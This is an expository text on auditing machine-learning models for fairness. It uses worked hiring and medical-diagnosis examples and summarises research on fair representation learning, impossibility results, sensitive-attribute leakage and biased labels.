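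## When a dependence is unfair and when it is not

Even if an audit has recovered the right factors, named them correctly and measured exactly how much a prediction depends on each one, its measurements don't show why the factors are related or what the decision is for. Both are needed to judge whether a dependence is fair.

### A group gap with no weight on the attribute

Suppose half the applicants are women (a = −1) and half are men (a = +1). Let d be an applicant's relevant experience, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between a and d is 0.5, and the hiring score is s = 3d.

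The score puts no weight on a, so an auditor who changes a and holds d fixed will see no effect. But men average 0.5 on d and women average −0.5, so their average scores are 1.5 and −1.5. If experience is normally distributed within each sex and the employer shortlists everyone with a positive score, 72% of the men and 28% of the women will make the shortlist.

If the job requires this experience, many people would accept the gap, though others would say an employer shouldn't pass on disadvantages from earlier in women's careers. If the job hardly requires it, the score is hard to defend even though it doesn't use sex directly. If d is actually a manager's rating that marks women down, the bias was in the data before the model was trained. The numbers are the same in all three cases. Counterfactual fairness also depends on the explanation, because the score violates it if sex influenced d.

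The employer could close the gap by changing the score to 3d − 1.5a. Both sexes would then average 0, but a woman would score 3 points more than a man with the same experience. With these data, the employer can't both ignore sex and equalise the averages while the score relies on d in this way.

### Using an attribute to make error rates more equal

Suppose a blood marker is naturally one unit higher in men than in women. It averages 0 in healthy women, 2 in ill women, 1 in healthy men and 3 in ill men, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of each sex is ill. A model without access to the patient's sex is most accurate with a single cutoff of 1.5. It misses 31% of the ill women but only 7% of the ill men, and wrongly flags 7% of the healthy women and 31% of the healthy men. With a cutoff of 1 for women and 2 for men, all four error rates are 16%. Here the dependence on sex makes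 the model both more accurate and, by equalized odds, fairer.

In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return within three years in 4,230 patients who had had surgery in Southern California. The table compares a model that omits race and ethnicity with separate models for each group. Both approaches flag patients whose predicted risk is at least 5%.

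| Group | Missed recurrences, race omitted | Missed recurrences, separate models | False alarms, race omitted | False alarms, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 8.4% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| Black | 8.3% | 8.3% | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 8.3% | 70.0% | 85.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 9.5% | 64.4% | 70.6% |
| Largest gap (points) | 8.9 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 24.1 |

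Separate models nearly equalised the share of missed recurrences, but much of the change came from missing more recurrences in White patients. The gap in false alarms more than quadrupled. Khor and colleagues chose a low threshold because a missed recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test, which is a reason to care more about the gap in missed recurrences than the gap in false alarms. The intervals around the two gaps in missed recurrences overlap widely, so the improvement is uncertain. A simpler model, which added race as a predictor and let its effect vary with cancer stage, had the most similar calibration across groups, meaning its predicted risks matched the actual rates about equally well in each group.

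Other research is mixed on whether using group membership improves predictions. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), tools that predict reoffending without using gender tend to overestimate women's risk, and adding group membership can typically correct such errors. But *When Personalization Harms* (2022) reports that race-specific clinical models can perform worse for some groups, including Black men, and recommends including race only where there is evidence that it helps.

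### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give a causal account of why a model learns to use a sensitive attribute at all. A patient has a condition Z, which nobody observes directly. It produces signs X_Z in a medical scan. The attribute A produces other features X_A, such as skin colour, and Y is the recorded diagnosis. A dataset is unbiased if X_A adds nothing once X_Z is known:

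P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this equation, and each has fair and unfair versions.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the condition is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to the skin clinics that supply the data |
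| Presentation | How the condition looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of breast density | Referral policies send patients in different places for scans at different stages of disease |
| Annotation | How doctors or software assign the label | Doctors take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software that reads diagnoses from radiology reports makes more mistakes in one language |

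Jones and colleagues stress that one cannot tell a fair dependence from an unfair one from the data alone. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining doctors using the model in an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would still exist there. If so, the model should use that difference.

For prevalence, suppose 40 of every 100 people are ill in both groups, but half of the ill people in group 1 never reach a clinic. The data then include 20 ill patients among 80 in group 1, or 25%. When a scan is uninformative, a model that can detect the group predicts a risk of 25% for group 1 and 40% for group 0. Removing the attribute makes the model predict the pooled rate of 33% for everyone, which is closer to the true 40% for group 1 but further from it for group 0. If the true rates are instead 25% and 40%, removing the attribute makes both predictions worse. In either case, removal has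 no effect when the scan alone is enough to make the diagnosis.

The blood marker is an example of a presentation disparity, and removing sex made its errors more frequent and less equal. But if men's readings were a unit higher only because their clinic had a faulty machine, and the clinic then repaired it, the model with separate cutoffs would still use 2 for men and would miss half of the ill men. The model with a single cutoff of 1.5 would miss 31% of them, so removing sex would help. Removing sex would make no difference if the marker separated ill from healthy patients so widely that one cutoff worked for everybody.

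In the annotation case, suppose 40 people in each group have unmistakable signs of disease, but doctors recorded only 16 of those in group 1 as ill. A model that can detect the group gives these 40 people in group 1 a 40% probability of disease and, at a cutoff of 50%, classifies them all as healthy. With the group attribute removed, the probability is 56/80, or 70%, for everyone with these signs, and the model classifies them all as ill. Removal helps here because the other group supplies enough correct labels, though it also lowers that group's probability from 100% to 70%. If the model could not detect the group, removal would change nothing. If the different standards are medically justified, as with age and osteoporosis, removal discards information the diagnosis needs.

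### When removal can improve predictions

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) turn this account into a theorem about fair representation learning, which trains a network to make its representation independent of the attribute. They compare this method with an ideal ordinary model that keeps all the information relevant to the label and nothing else.

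1. If the training data are unbiased, the ordinary model already ignores X_A, so removal does nothing.
2. If the training data are biased and the model's future cases have the same bias, X_A helps to predict the label, so removal loses useful information.
3. Removal can therefore remove something without losing useful information only if the future cases differ from the training data.

A model trained on too little data might pick up irrelevant sensitive features, and removal could then help even in the first case.

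Jones and colleagues tested the idea on five collections of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, using 11 combinations of collection and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased, then damaged it for one group (women, non-White patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin). They created a prevalence disparity by deleting half of that group's ill patients, a presentation disparity by making half of the ill patients' images less sharp, and an annotation disparity by relabelling half of the ill patients as healthy. They trained an ordinary network and two fair representation methods five times on each version of the data, for 660 runs, and tested them on undamaged data.

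When the training data were also undamaged, the main fair method was about as accurate as the ordinary network, or less accurate, for both groups in all 11 combinations. When the researchers had damaged the training images, the method improved accuracy for the affected group, but only where a classifier could easily recognise the group from the image. It helped little with the other two disparities. This result counts against the suggestion in *No Fair Lunch* that such methods may suit unfair prevalence disparities. The benefit was also smaller than expected from the annotation arithmetic, so the trained networks probably lost useful information along with the attribute.

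The fair method did better when a classifier could recognise the group more easily. The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between this AUC and how well the method did was 0.60 for the undamaged group and 0.56 for the damaged one. Where the group was hard to recognise, the method made predictions substantially worse for everyone. Jones and colleagues suspect that group and disease features are more entangled in such images. They add that proving that these methods work under changed conditions would require showing that X_Z is identifiable, because independence from A does not guarantee that the network has recovered the signs of disease.

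Jones and colleagues concede that the injected bias is unlikely to reproduce the complexity of real bias. The original collections probably also contain biases of their own.

### No representation is fair for every use

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that developers cannot, in general, certify a representation once and let anyone build fair models on it, as some hope to do.

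No rule that accepts some people and rejects others satisfies demographic parity in every population. Such a rule always accepts someone in one group and rejects someone in the other. In a population made up equally of people like these two, it accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other. This example is extreme, but the mix of applicants to a university course changes every year, and a representation that produced equal acceptance rates last year may not do so again.

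For equalized odds, the problem arises even when the population stays the same. Suppose the same people apply for jobs as translators and as accountants, and a representation allows perfect predictions of who is qualified for each. A careless or malicious employer could use the rule for translators to choose accountants. To guarantee fairness, the representation would have to ensure that the translator rule satisfied equalized odds when used for accountants, and that the accountant rule did so when used for translators. Lechner and colleagues prove that, unless the same people are qualified for both jobs, this is possible only if equal shares of women and men are qualified for each.

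They also prove that nobody can judge a feature without knowing which other features the model has. In the blood marker example, deleting sex made the error rates less equal. Suppose instead that the marker is unavailable, and that slightly more than half of the men and slightly fewer than half of the women are ill. The most accurate rule based on sex alone classifies every man as ill and every woman as healthy, and deleting sex makes the error rates equal.

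These theorems concern guarantees that cover every population or every use. They need not apply when an auditor tests one model on its actual applicants, but the auditor has to repeat the test when the applicants or the task change.

Even for a single task, independence can conflict with accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their rates of positive outcomes. In the earlier hiring example, where 20 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men are qualified, the error rates must total at least 40 percentage points. An employer who knew exactly who was qualified could reach this minimum by shortlisting 40 of each, accepting 20 unqualified women and rejecting 20 qualified men. When the groups have equal rates of positive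 outcomes, this conflict disappears, and *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can then satisfy seven group criteria exactly.

### Hiding demographics does not make a medical model fair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that a representation free of demographic information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. It isn't necessary because accurate predictions can reveal a patient's demographic group. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so even a perfect detector's outputs are associated with sex.

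A weaker requirement is that the representation be independent of the group among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for differences in prevalence but not in severity. Suppose the ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease. To make the two groups' representations match, the network has to give a moderately ill patient from that group the same representation as a mildly ill patient from the other. The encoder then treats equally ill patients from the two groups differently, much as the term −1.5a treated equally experienced women and men differently. Independence also depends on the dataset, so a network whose representation is independent of sex at one hospital may produce one that depends on sex at another.

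Petersen and colleagues suggest that encoding demographics could even help. A network might learn only the aspects of sex or ethnicity that matter for a diagnosis, and represent them on a continuous scale instead of as fixed categories, which might serve mixed-race or nonbinary patients better. They call this a highly idealised view. In practice, they advise comparing performance across many patient groups, because a model that encodes demographics could still discriminate. They also accept that milder methods, which discourage a network from encoding a group more strongly than necessary, may be useful.

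### Sensitive information in supposedly fair representations

Methods designed to hide a sensitive attribute often fail. The main advantage of these methods, according to Cerrato and colleagues, is that they separate responsibilities. A trusted regulator sees the attribute, produces a representation without it and gives that representation to companies, which can then train any model they like. This works only if nobody can recover the attribute from the representation.

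Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, varying how strongly each method prioritised fairness over accuracy. Earlier researchers had usually checked for leaks with a few classifiers, but Cerrato and colleagues used automated machine learning, which tries many kinds of model and settings. They ran about 110,000 of these searches and 225,000 ordinary model fits.

Four methods add random noise or round the representation coarsely. At high fairness settings, the searches predicted the attribute from these methods' representations little better than chance. The other four do neither, and the searches predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all settings. This fits the earlier theorem that many deterministic networks lose no information about the attribute. A version of one method with the common ReLU activation function, which the theorem doesn't cover, also leaked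 information about the attribute.

Some of the leaking methods made fair decisions. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, one method that trains a network against an adversary made similar decisions across groups, but its representation still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a weak final classifier can look fair because it predicts the outcome poorly. A company that trained a stronger classifier on the same representation could bring the disparity back. So an auditor can't infer from fair decisions that a representation is safe to share.

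### Biased labels

*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a well-known case from 2019 in which an algorithm selected patients for extra care by treating their past use of health care as a measure of need. Black patients had used less care, largely because they faced barriers to getting it, so the algorithm was less likely to select them even when they were sicker.

Inspecting the representation cannot reveal such a problem by itself. Two towns could have identical records, in which group 0 averages ten visits to the doctor a year and group 1 averages seven. In one town, group 1 is healthier and needs only seven visits, while in the other it needs ten but people can't get appointments. Training would produce the same network in both towns, with the same coordinates and the same dependence on group. Even recovering the factors behind the records perfectly would not help, because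 the records do not contain the difference. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as medical examinations of a sample from each group.

Equalized odds doesn't help either. It assumes the labels are accurate, so a model that perfectly predicts the number of visits satisfies it in both towns.

The representation does affect how much harm biased labels do. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a random 25% of one group's ill patients as healthy in the same 11 combinations of images and attributes. They trained ten networks on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them against the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier's AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. The mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to recognise. A network that can't tell the groups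 apart must apply the same standard to both, so the other group's correct labels reduce the harm to the mislabelled group.

An auditor can therefore treat strong encoding as a sign that biased labels would do more damage, but not as a sign that the labels are biased. A more specific clue to biased labels is a prediction that changes with the group while the recorded signs of disease stay the same. Doctors may have labelled the groups differently, or the disease may take a different form in each group. Relabelling a sample of cases from both groups by a single standard would help to show which explanation is right.

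### Diagnosing the cause of a gap

Latent audits can still narrow down the cause of a gap, which outcome tests can't do. For example, a score of 3d and a score of 1.5a both average 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women. If an auditor changes a and holds d fixed, the 1.5a score moves by 3 points and the 3d score doesn't move. The employer should then drop a from the 1.5a score. For the 3d score, the question is whether the job needs d. The chest X-ray experiments in which accuracy gaps persisted after erasure likewise suggest looking for causes other than a linear use of race, such as differences in how the disease appears in each group.

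The cause of a disparity matters because the remedies differ. For unfair disparities, Jones and colleagues recommend more balanced data or representations without the attribute in some cases, and consistent relabelling where the annotation causes the disparity. For fair ones, they recommend ordinary training, and sometimes giving the model the attribute explicitly. A latent audit alone isn't enough to choose between these remedies, because Z is unobserved and whether the dependence is fair remains an ethical question. Outcome tests can detect harms from factors that the latent audit missed or misnamed, so each kind of audit makes up for some of the other's failures.

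Latent audits require much more access to the model.

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Do decisions differ between groups? | The model's outputs, and each person's group or a good estimate of it |
| Does the model encode the attribute? | Its activations for each case, and some attribute labels |
| Does the prediction use it? | The ability to change activations and run the remaining layers |
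| Would a retrained model have the same factors? | Several trained copies, or the training data and code |
| Are the labels biased? | The training labels, an account of how people or software assigned them, and an independent measure of the outcome |

Access to a model's answers alone is enough only for the first row of the table, so Karvonen and Marks could edit activations only in the open models they studied. To go further with a closed model, an auditor needs the developer's cooperation. The developer could run the auditor's tests on its own servers and keep the weights private, but the auditor would then need a way to confirm that the tested model is the one making the decisions.
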